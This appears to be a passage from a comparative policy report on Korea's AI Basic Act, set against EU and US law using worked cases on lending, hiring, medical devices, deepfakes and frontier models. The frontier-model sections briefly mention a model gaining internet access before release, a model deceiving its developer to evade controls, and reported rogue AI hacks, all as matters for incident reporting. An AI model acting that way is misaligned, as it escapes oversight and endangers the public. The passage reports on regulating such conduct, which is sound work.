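Activity in the first year consisted mostly of enquiries. By late September the support desk had received the 461 online enquiries described earlier, almost half of them about transparency, which is also the Singapore company's main concern. MSIT does not seem to have published any count of investigations, orders or fines. Because the exception is so narrow, there may well have been no investigations.

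The best-known figure on readiness is from before the Act took effect. Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups in December 2025, and 98 per cent did not feel ready to comply, as Seungmin Helen Lee reports. The decree was still a draft and MSIT had not issued the final Guidelines, so companies had little basis for feeling ready. The survey is good evidence that start-ups needed help in January 2026, but it cannot show how many were still unprepared in December 2026. It also covers only Korean start-ups. A large foreign provider that already labels its output for other markets would be in a better position.

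The government's preparations were also incomplete. Article 11 provides for an AI Policy Center to support policy-making, but Lee found in July 2026 that the government had not yet set it up.

In October, the cloud provider AWS praised South Korea's focus on guidance over punishment as a model for other countries, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*. AWS sells AI services in Korea and benefits from mild enforcement, so its praise is weak evidence that the approach protects users.

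### The case for and against the grace period

MSIT considered suspending fines well before it announced the grace period. Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time* that in June 2025 the ministry told the new president's planning team that a suspension would have much the same effect as delaying the provision on fines. At least one lawmaker wanted to go further and postpone implementation until January 2029. In October, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told a parliamentary audit that AI start-ups felt significant pressure over investigations and that he was considering a grace period to relieve it (The Asia Business Daily). According to Digital Today, the government wanted a soft landing that would let the market adapt.

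Companies did have very little time. Comments on the draft decree closed only 31 days before MSIT published the Guidelines, which was also the day the decree took effect. Nine months later, neither Notice was final. It would be unfair to punish a hospital software company for an inadequate risk management plan while the ministry is still deciding what such a plan should contain.

This argument is weaker for some duties than for others. The Singapore company needs no further guidance to count its Korean users or to add a line saying that its chatbot runs on AI. From the summer of 2026, MSIT could have enforced the duties to give notice and appoint a representative, while giving companies more time to meet the duties on high-impact AI. That would also have put most of the early pressure on large foreign services rather than on the start-ups the government wanted to protect.

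Seungmin Helen Lee similarly recommends that Korea enforce the Act in phases instead of extending the grace period, and that it raise the fines, since the maximum of 30 million won means little to most medium-sized and large companies. Ending the grace period without raising the fines would not deter a company that earns that amount in 15 minutes.

The lawyer Kang Ji-won told the November policy forum that companies should not put off managing risks just because the criteria are unclear, 김 reports. A grace period without an end date makes it easier for companies to put this off.

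Critics also object that victims have no remedy. Lee cites Grok, which in January 2026 let people turn ordinary photos into sexually explicit ones. The AI Basic Act would require a label on such a picture, but the label would do little to protect the woman shown. Her protection comes mainly from criminal law, which punishes people who make sexual deepfakes and, since 2024, those who view them.

Ending the grace period would not fill this gap, because administrative fines go to the state. Jeong Jun-hwa, the National Assembly researcher who criticized the Act's treatment of compensation, wants a discussion of how to connect the Act with existing damages law and insurance.

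Suppose the chatbot gives a small exporter in Busan a false customs rule, and she loses 5 million won as a result. She could sue under general law, but she would have to show what the company did wrong, and the company is in Singapore. Compulsory insurance could pay her without a long trial abroad. Jeong did not propose a particular scheme.

The grace period does harm victims indirectly. An investigation can produce documents and findings that a victim could later use in court, but during that period MSIT investigates only exceptional cases. Most victims therefore have to find this evidence themselves, which is especially hard when the provider is abroad.

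### Amending the Act and the November 2026 framework

The presidential council has asked for changes to the Act since its AI Action Plan of February 2026. According to Park, Item 34 of the plan mandates amendments to correct flaws in how the Act divides responsibility. The plan aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, and regulatory reform is one of its twelve fields of work towards that goal. The amendments are therefore likely to remove some duties as well as clarify others. MSIT has also opened a formal forum where industry, academics and civil society can discuss changes, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*.

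Item 34 would change little for the Singapore company while it deals directly with the public, because most of its users are also the people it affects. A clearer division of duties would matter more if the company began licensing its model to Korean firms.

On 6 November 2026 the council adopted a framework for future AI laws. The immediate reason was the number of bills. 박종진 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, reports that in about 29 months members of the current Assembly had proposed 477 bills that mention AI, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. That is about 16 a month, up from 3 or 4.

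The framework sorts AI laws into four fields: developing AI, spreading its use across industries, ensuring safety and trust, and preventing misuse. It then gives ministries four directions:

- Centre legislation on the AI Basic Act.
- Close the gap in the law on defence and security.
- Make duties more predictable for operators.
- Respond immediately when AI causes harm.

A ministry should consider amending the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one. The council's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said that companies should be able to predict the rules and the public should feel secure (조벼리).

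The fourth direction is hard to reconcile with the grace period. If the chatbot began producing fake bank notices tomorrow, MSIT would first have to decide whether the harm was exceptional enough to investigate. Police could pursue the fraudsters under existing law, but MSIT would need a wider exception to the grace period to respond immediately under the AI Basic Act.

The framework guides ministries but cannot stop members of the Assembly from introducing separate bills. Its first test may be the communications regulator's planned law on users of AI services, which would cover the same chatbot. Under the framework, the regulator should first consider whether amending existing laws could give users the same rights. If it still proposes a separate law, the Singapore company may have to answer to two regulators for the chatbot.

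## The same cases under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its two main roles are the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses a system professionally. The bank, the retailer and the hospital are all deployers, which explains most of the differences from Korean law.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed some of the duties. The dates in the table reflect its official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

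| Case | Korea | EU | EU rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan score | Status depends partly on the loan officer; a bank with its own model may have no duties | High-risk whatever the officer does; the bank has duties | 2 December 2027 |
| Rejected applicant | The supplier explains the tool to the retailer | The retailer explains the decision to the applicant | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in effect |
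| Scan software | Duties for developer and distributor, with exemptions under device law | Duties for developer and hospital; an outside body checks the software before sale | 2 August 2028 |
| Realistic video | The generator's operator adds a visible label | The operator adds a machine-readable mark and the studio discloses the deepfake | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marks from older generators) |
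| Frontier model | Duties from 10^26 operations, with two further conditions | Strictest duties presumed above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

### The loan score

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can become high-risk. The first applies to AI in products that need an independent safety check under EU product law, such as many medical devices. The second applies to the uses listed under eight areas in Annex III. These include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, so the annex covers the bank's model.

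Annex III is also clear about some uses whose status is still open in Korea. It covers the pricing of life and health insurance, but not car insurance. It also covers AI that allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits, which one of Korea's 2026 bills would add to the high-impact category.

A provider can avoid high-risk status if its system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts loan applications by date could qualify. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the provider must document its assessment. It must also register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the database entry, so outsiders will see which exception the provider relied on but not why.

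The bank cannot use this exception. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas points out that a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their financial situation, and a loan score does that. A bank whose officers overturn 2 decisions in 1,000 therefore has the same status as one whose officers overturn 150. This rule is cruder than Korea's because it makes no allowance for careful human review. But the bank knows its status in advance and cannot change it by adding a nominal reviewer.

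A bank that builds a model for its own use has duties as both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the marked-up text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The bank must also assess the model's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, whereas operators in Korea only have to make an effort to do so.

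If the bank instead uses a general office assistant to grade loan applications, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This rule is close to what the business federation FKI wants in Korea. Under the Omnibus, the assistant's original provider must give the bank documentation, information about known weaknesses and technical access. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system, and many suppliers will presumably include such a statement in their terms.

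### Checks before sale

Korea's self-review establishes whether a system is high-impact. The EU's conformity assessment comes after a system has been classified as high-risk, and establishes whether it meets the requirements for such systems. The provider must complete this assessment before selling the system. The requirements listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* include data quality, automatic logging, human oversight and accuracy.

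For loan scoring and hiring, however, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the two laws are closer here than the term suggests. The main difference is that the EU provider must measure its system against binding requirements and sign a declaration that it meets them, while Korea's detailed Notice will only be a recommendation. If an EU authority later finds a fault, it can compare the system with the provider's declaration.

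### The rejected applicant

As a deployer, the retailer will have to tell the applicant that it uses high-risk AI in the decision. She can then use her right under Article 86 to an explanation from the retailer itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

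The applicant has this right if three conditions are met. The retailer must have based its decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, which includes hiring tools. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A manager's review does not remove the right, as long as the decision still rests on the AI's output. In Korea, such a review could remove both her data protection right and the tool's high-impact status.

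| | Korea's explanation plan (Article 34) | EU right to explanation (Article 86) |
|---|---|---|
| Who explains | Developer and deployer in the Korean sense | The employer |
| Who can demand it | Not specified; the employer, on MSIT's reading | The applicant |
| Individual result | As far as technically feasible | Main elements of the decision |
| Training data | Overview | Not mentioned |
| Published in advance | Main points | No |

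Article 86 makes no exception for explanations that are technically infeasible, so the retailer must give one even if it bought a neural network that nobody can fully interpret. But the wording may allow a poor explanation. The retailer might write, "Our software gave you 51 points and we reject everyone below 60." That describes the AI's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but the applicant still doesn't know that she was rejected because of her low rating for experience.

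The European consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The retailer's answer would fail that test because it does not let her discover that the tool misread her employment dates. BEUC's reading fits the word "meaningful" better, but no court seems to have ruled on it yet.

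Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore expects it to have limited practical effect beside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to that customer's data, and suggested that a company could describe how different data would have changed the result.

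The applicant therefore has a better argument under the GDPR for being told that a rating of 58 would have passed her. The court also ruled that a company relying on a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A Korean company, by contrast, can leave trade secrets out of the explanation plan it publishes. Article 86 adds most when a person makes the final decision based on the AI's output, since the GDPR right is less certain in those cases.

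The applicant probably cannot use Article 86 today. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The Omnibus left that date unchanged but postponed Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk. The applicant can argue that Article 86 only requires a system to be listed in Annex III. The retailer probably has the stronger argument, that no listed system is legally high-risk before December 2027.

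The rule for older systems could matter even more than the delay. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. If the retailer keeps using a tool from 2026 unchanged, its applicants might never gain the right under Article 86, though they would still have their rights under the GDPR.

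### The hospital device

EU device law requires an independent testing organization, called a notified body, to assess most diagnostic software. The scan software is therefore high-risk. The simpler version, which only moves suspicious scans to the top of a doctor's list, is probably high-risk too, although MSIT's Guideline would probably not count it as high-impact. Under the Omnibus, the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment, so the developer does not need two separate procedures.

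Like Korea, the EU plans exemptions for overlapping duties. The Commission can limit duties under the AI Act where product law protects people at least as well, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. It must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027.

The hospital has its own duties under EU law. It must put trained staff in charge of human oversight, monitor the software, tell the provider about serious incidents and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Reports from many hospitals could help the provider notice a pattern of errors that a single hospital would miss. Korea's Article 34 does not require such reports.

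The distributor has less to do than in Korea. Park explains that the distributor mainly has to check that the software carries the CE mark, which shows conformity with EU rules, and avoid supplying software that does not comply. If the distributor makes the software more sensitive, it becomes the new provider if the change affects compliance and the developer's original assessment did not foresee it. Using a setting that the developer assessed in advance causes no difficulty. The Korean draft decree is unclear on how to treat such changes.

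EU law does less for the woman the hospital sent home. The right to an explanation covers only systems listed in Annex III, which leaves out ordinary medical devices but includes systems for emergency patient triage. A program that decides which emergency scans a doctor sees first might count as triage, so patients could have a right to an explanation when a hospital uses this simpler product but not when it uses other diagnostic software.

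### The video

Under Article 50, the company running the generator must mark its output in a form that software can detect, and the studio must disclose that a realistic clip is AI-generated. The definition of a deepfake includes places and events as well as people, so it covers the clip of the flood in Busan. Someone who reposts the clip privately does not have to disclose this, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

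The EU's division of duties suits the exception for artistic works better than Korea's, because the studio knows what the clip is for. But if the studio discloses nothing, EU viewers may see the flood clip with no visible label, since the operator does not have to add a logo. Under Korea's law, viewers would still see the logo if the studio left it in place. A law that required both the hidden mark and a disclosure by the studio, with a visible logo by default, would protect viewers better than either law does now.

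The EU also exempts generators from marking output when they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the material or its meaning. This exemption is more precise than the Korean bill that would exempt background generation. Under the EU rule, an image of a street would need no mark if the generator only brightened it, but it would need one if the generator added a flood.

These duties apply now. Generators already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 were still a draft when the Omnibus appeared in July. European companies, like Korean ones, therefore had to prepare without final guidance. A Korean studio may also need to comply, because the Act covers foreign deployers whose AI output people use in the EU.

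### Banned practices

Korea's Act bans no practices, while the EU AI Act bans ten, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban very probably covers job interviews. If the retailer's tool deducted points because the rejected applicant's face looked nervous, its use would be illegal in the EU, whereas in Korea the supplier would only have to manage the risk. The ban would not cover a tool that scored only the words of her answers.

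The two newest bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and cover AI that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They also apply to a general image generator if users can easily produce such images and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. Korea's AI Basic Act only requires such images to be labelled.

### The frontier model

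EU law regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build on them. Providers of these models must generally document them, inform the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training content. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely. Their providers must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

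The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model in our earlier example, with 9.6 × 10^25, is just below Korea's threshold but almost ten times the EU's. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, and can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. The Korean bill on high-risk models includes a similar power.

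The start-up that adds 2 × 10^23 operations to an open-weight model could have to assess the whole model in Korea, but it would be better off in the EU. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company normally becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The start-up's modification uses about 0.2 per cent.

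Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (이 and 남, 2026). The Commission can now demand access to a model, evaluate it, and restrict or recall it. Korea's AI Safety Institute has no such powers.

Neither law deals clearly with the unreleased model that gained access to the internet. The EU Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission may at least learn through the notification duty that a very large model exists.

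BSA's complaint about vague incident reports also applies partly to the EU AI Act. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, alongside death and serious damage to health, property or the environment.

### Fines

The maximum EU fines are €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving authorities false information. The maximum is normally the higher of the two figures, but for smaller companies it is the lower.

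Three per cent of a turnover of 1 trillion won is 30 billion won, a thousand times Korea's maximum for one breach. The Singapore chatbot company, with revenue of 6 billion won, could pay up to 180 million won for unmarked pictures, six times the Korean maximum. An EU authority could also fine it without first ordering it to add the labels.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, now also supervises most systems whose provider built the underlying model, including this chatbot. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income on a company that ignores its orders. For the larger company, this could be about 137 million won a day.

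The Act's 3 per cent maximum does not apply to Article 86, so the penalty for a retailer that refuses an explanation will normally depend on national law.

### Where Korea is ahead in time

Korea's duties on high-impact AI started on 22 January 2026, over 22 months before the EU's equivalent duties for lending and hiring and about 30 months before those for medical devices. Korea also began requiring labels six months before the EU. But MSIT cannot impose fines until January 2027 at the earliest, so Korea's enforcement in lending and hiring will start at most about ten months before the EU's.

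The EU is ahead on banned practices and frontier models. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU postponed its high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Korea's Notices were similarly unfinished, but it let the duties begin and suspended the fines. Korean companies therefore gain experience earlier but have to guess what some duties require. Park reports that MSIT also plans to revise its impact assessment Guideline once the EU publishes its template. Korean companies that started early may then have to change their forms.

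### Two readings of the comparison

On one reading, close to MSIT's own, Korea has produced a lighter version of the EU Act that companies can actually follow. The Omnibus partly supports this reading, because it simplified documentation for smaller companies, weakened the duty to train staff about AI and made room for exemptions under product law. Park also notes that the EU needed common rules for its single market, a reason that does not apply to Korea.

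On the other reading, which is closer to the civic groups' view, Korea copied the EU Act's structure without its protections. The Korean Act lists sensitive areas and uses similar headings for its duties, but it bans nothing and, on MSIT's interpretation, protects the employer instead of the applicant.

The first reading is convincing on procedure. Korea could keep its self-review and low administrative costs without leaving the applicant unprotected, and the scan software already needs approval under device law. But the first reading does not explain why employers and hospitals are exempt. It would cost a large retailer little to tell an applicant that AI scored her and which facts counted most. The second reading is more accurate on the exemption, although most of the EU's own protection for her has not yet taken effect.

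이 and 남 quote Choi Kyoung-jin, president of the Korean Association for AI and Law, who thinks the government may draw on the EU's detailed criteria when it amends the rules on deepfakes and high-impact AI. The most valuable part to borrow would be the duties of those who use AI to make decisions. Korea could require them to inform people and explain decisions, with simpler rules for small businesses, without adopting CE marks or notified bodies.

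## The same cases under US state and federal law

The United States has no general federal law on AI. Federal laws on credit, employment and medical devices apply whether a person or a program makes the decision, and several states have passed AI laws. A borrower who is refused credit therefore has much the same rights in every state, but a rejected job applicant's rights depend heavily on where she lives.

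### The refused loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law from the 1970s, requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the bank must respond within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either state the specific, principal reasons for its refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B expressly rejects failure to reach a qualifying score as an explanation, so our bank could not simply write that the applicant scored below 600.

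The official interpretation of Regulation B describes how to find the reasons in a scoring system. The bank can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or just above the minimum, or with all applicants. Suppose she scores 570:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of people just above the minimum | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 150 | 210 | 230 |
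| Debts | 200 | 195 | 250 |
| Income | 220 | 200 | 190 |
| Total | 570 | 605 | 670 |

Compared with people just above the minimum, she does worse only on repayment history. Compared with all applicants, she also does worse on debts. The bank may use either comparison, so two honest banks could give her different reasons. The bank also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so "repayment history" can be enough even if the whole problem was one late payment.

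| | Korea's explanation plan (Article 34) | US adverse-action notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | An AI business operator, if the system is high-impact | Any lender that refuses credit |
| What the applicant receives | Whatever the plan provides for | The principal reasons for her refusal, or notice that she can ask for them |
| Limit of technical feasibility | Yes | No |
| Training data | Overview | Nothing |
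| Published in advance | Main points | No |

The US notice is more useful to the borrower because it is about her own case. The US duty applies to the bank as a lender even if it built its own model, and regardless of how far a loan officer relied on the score. Both points are uncertain under the Korean law. The US law also covers business credit, so the baker who borrows through her company could get reasons too.

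When the model is a neural network, the bank must estimate which factors mattered, using the approximate methods described earlier, and may in good faith name the wrong one in its notice. Korea's plan would at least give a regulator a description of the model and its training data.

Korea's Credit Information Act is closer to the US notice than the AI Basic Act is. Under the Credit Information Act, a borrower has to ask for the explanation but can then request a new calculation, which Regulation B does not offer. If a US bank used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the borrower get a free copy and dispute errors in it.

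Neither federal law requires the bank to mention AI, but Colorado will from January 2027. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* allows a bank to add a short statement about its software to the federal notice instead of sending a separate one.

### The rejected job applicant

Federal law bans discrimination in hiring but does not generally require an employer to explain a rejection. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 to address this gap, then postponed its start date to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to challenge the law. According to the National Law Review, xAI and the state's attorney general jointly asked for a stay of enforcement, which the court granted on 27 April. The governor signed a replacement law on 14 May, so the original never took effect.

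Colorado's new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. The remaining requirements are mostly about informing people.

It would help the applicant more than Korea's Act does, because it treats the retailer as the deployer and includes job applicants among the "consumers" it protects. The retailer must tell her beforehand that it uses the tool, but a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the retailer must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. She can then ask for more information, including the tool's name and the types and sources of data the tool used.

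The law covers any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. A manager's review could remove her rights in Korea, but it would not do so under this law if the score still influenced the manager.

If the tool misread her employment dates, she can have them corrected, though the law expressly excludes scores from the right to correction. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who looks at the evidence and has authority to overturn the decision. However, the retailer has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a company with 20,000 applicants may argue that individual reviews cost too much.

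The statute does not clearly require the retailer to tell her which factors lowered her score. A description of the tool's role might give only her score and the cutoff, and federal law forbids a bank to rely on such an answer. Colorado's attorney general can require a fuller answer through rules, and the August 2026 draft proposed detailed standards for these disclosures (Byte Back, 2026).

Colorado requires developers to give deployers the information deployers need to answer applicants, and to tell them if any of it is withheld. The business federation FKI wants a similar duty to hand over information in Korea, but in Colorado the information goes to the company that makes the decision.

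Colorado will probably also enforce its law lightly at first. The attorney general's office published a revised draft of the rules on 6 October and has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objects that this promise is not binding and asks for either at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties or a formal grace period. Until 2030, companies also normally get 60 days to correct a breach before the attorney general can sue.

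After that, the maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, about the same as Korea's 30 million won. But under Colorado's consumer law, each affected consumer counts as a separate violation, so a retailer that failed to inform 300 rejected applicants could face up to $6 million in penalties. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the legislature budgeted for just 0.4 of an extra post in the first year.

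California's rules on automated decisions begin to apply on the same day but cover fewer cases. They apply only to businesses above certain size thresholds, and only where the system substantially replaces human judgment (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The retailer's tool would qualify because nobody looks at the applications. The applicant could then learn how the tool processed her information and what its output was, which should include the 51 points. She might have no right to opt out or appeal, since California exempts hiring tools that assess only the ability to do the job and don't unlawfully discriminate.

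Some narrower rules already apply. Illinois requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring. Employers there must also explain how the AI works and get the applicant's consent before using it to analyse a recorded interview. New York City requires many automated hiring tools to undergo an independent bias audit every year, with a summary of the results published.

The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool passes 200 of 400 men and 120 of 300 women, the rates are 50 and 40 per cent, and the women's "impact ratio" is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. An impact assessment in Korea could contain the same figure. The ratio can reveal a pattern that no single applicant could detect, but this applicant could not learn from it that the tool had misread her dates.

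### The hospital, the video and the chatbot

Colorado's decision-making law mostly leaves hospital AI to health regulators. It exempts medical devices that the federal Food and Drug Administration oversees, which would normally include the scan software. Hospitals must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. The woman in our example would know a little more than she would in Korea, where the hospital has no obligations under MSIT's reading.

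California's AI Transparency Act, which takes effect on 2 August 2026, would treat the flood video in nearly the opposite way to Korea's law. The provider of a generator with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in the file, which helps investigators, and offer the studio a visible label, which the studio can decline. Korea requires the visible label, which helps ordinary viewers, and makes the hidden mark optional.

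Since June 2026, New York has required anyone who produces an advertisement to disclose any artificial performer they know it contains. The studio would have to disclose its invented reporter if the reporter promoted rubber boots, but not if the clip were presented as news.

The Singapore chatbot company could also have duties in Colorado. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, a separate law requires chatbot operators, starting in January 2027, to tell users they are talking to AI, estimate users' ages and prepare for conversations about suicide. Of these duties, Korea's Act includes only telling users they are talking to AI.

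### The frontier model

In November 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) cited a US standard for its threshold, naming California's law as its example. In January of that year, President Trump had revoked the federal order that used the figure of 10^26.

That law is SB 53, in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act largely copies it and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table draws on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and on the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act before its effective date.

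| | Korea, Article 32 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least 10^26 operations, with two further conditions | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Published safety framework | Not required | Required | Required, "in detail" |
| First incident report | 24 hours (draft Notice) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
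| Whistleblower protection | None in the article | For staff who handle these risks | None |
| Maximum penalty | 30 million won, after ignoring an order | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The main difference in method is the safety framework, in which a large developer must publish how it tests for catastrophic risks, what results would require safeguards, and how it uses outside assessors. The developer must follow its own framework or risk a penalty. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this as trusting companies to design their safety practices while letting the government check their claims.

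In Korea, the ministry instead specifies how companies must comply, and companies report to the minister. A published framework lets outside researchers notice when a company weakens its promises. But because the company writes the framework itself, it can keep the promises vague and so easier to meet. Korea could combine the two approaches by setting minimum contents in its Notice and requiring publication.

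Both states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert help with a biological weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack. Article 32, by contrast, covers risks to life, safety and fundamental rights more generally.

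Incident reporting differs in the same way. Korea's draft would make the developer report the failure of the hospital's emergency call system. In California, loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. California also requires a report if a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 was too narrow to cover the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI. The governor had vetoed a stronger bill, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, considers the gap in SB 53 a mistake. Korea's Guideline gives broader examples of incidents, including leaks of personal data and loss of control, according to Eichen. The draft Notice would still exclude most near misses.

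New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. This is a good answer to BSA's question about when the period should start.

US state law handles the model that gained access to the internet before release better than Korean law does. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training such a model. Its framework must cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and it must normally send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months. The internet access alone might still not be a reportable incident, but the state would have some information about models that the public cannot use.

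The start-up that adds 2 × 10^23 operations to an open-weight model also probably faces less legal risk. Both states count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold, but they define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and the start-up itself has used only a five-hundredth of the threshold.

California bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. These protections cover only staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this limit to late amendments. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a falsified test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According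 to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York dropped whistleblower protection and outside audits from the final text of its RAISE Act.

New York adds a registration duty. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. It must also pay a share of the supervising office's costs. A similar charge could help Korea's AI Safety Institute pay for longer and more expensive tests.

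Illinois has also passed a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It requires annual independent audits, the Taiwanese news service SUN MEDIA (2026) reports. A bill proposed by California's attorney general and a state senator would set "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026)). SB 53 already requires a state department to recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. If California drops the 10^26 threshold, MSIT will lose its main foreign precedent for it.

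### The federal position in December 2026

Congress has neither regulated frontier models nor overridden the state laws. In 2025, Republicans tried to use a large budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the clause before passing the bill. An attempt to do the same through the annual defence bill also failed later that year.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over such laws, and it singled out Colorado's original law. The order cannot override state laws without an act of Congress or a court ruling, so companies still have to comply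 with SB 53 and prepare for the RAISE Act.

On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law. Park lists their six themes: protecting children, safeguarding communities, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship, enabling innovation, and educating Americans. Catastrophic risk from frontier models is not one of them. The recommendations have not become law.

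The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further than Article 32. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit them to a federal testing programme before release or pay penalties of at least $1 million a day. This would give the US government the access that Korea's AI Safety Institute lacks. The bill has not passed and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

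California and New York can each accept reports under a future federal rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least equivalent, although New York would still require copies. Korea has no comparable arrangement for US reports. Such an arrangement would save companies from describing the same incident in several formats.

### Trade pressure on Korea

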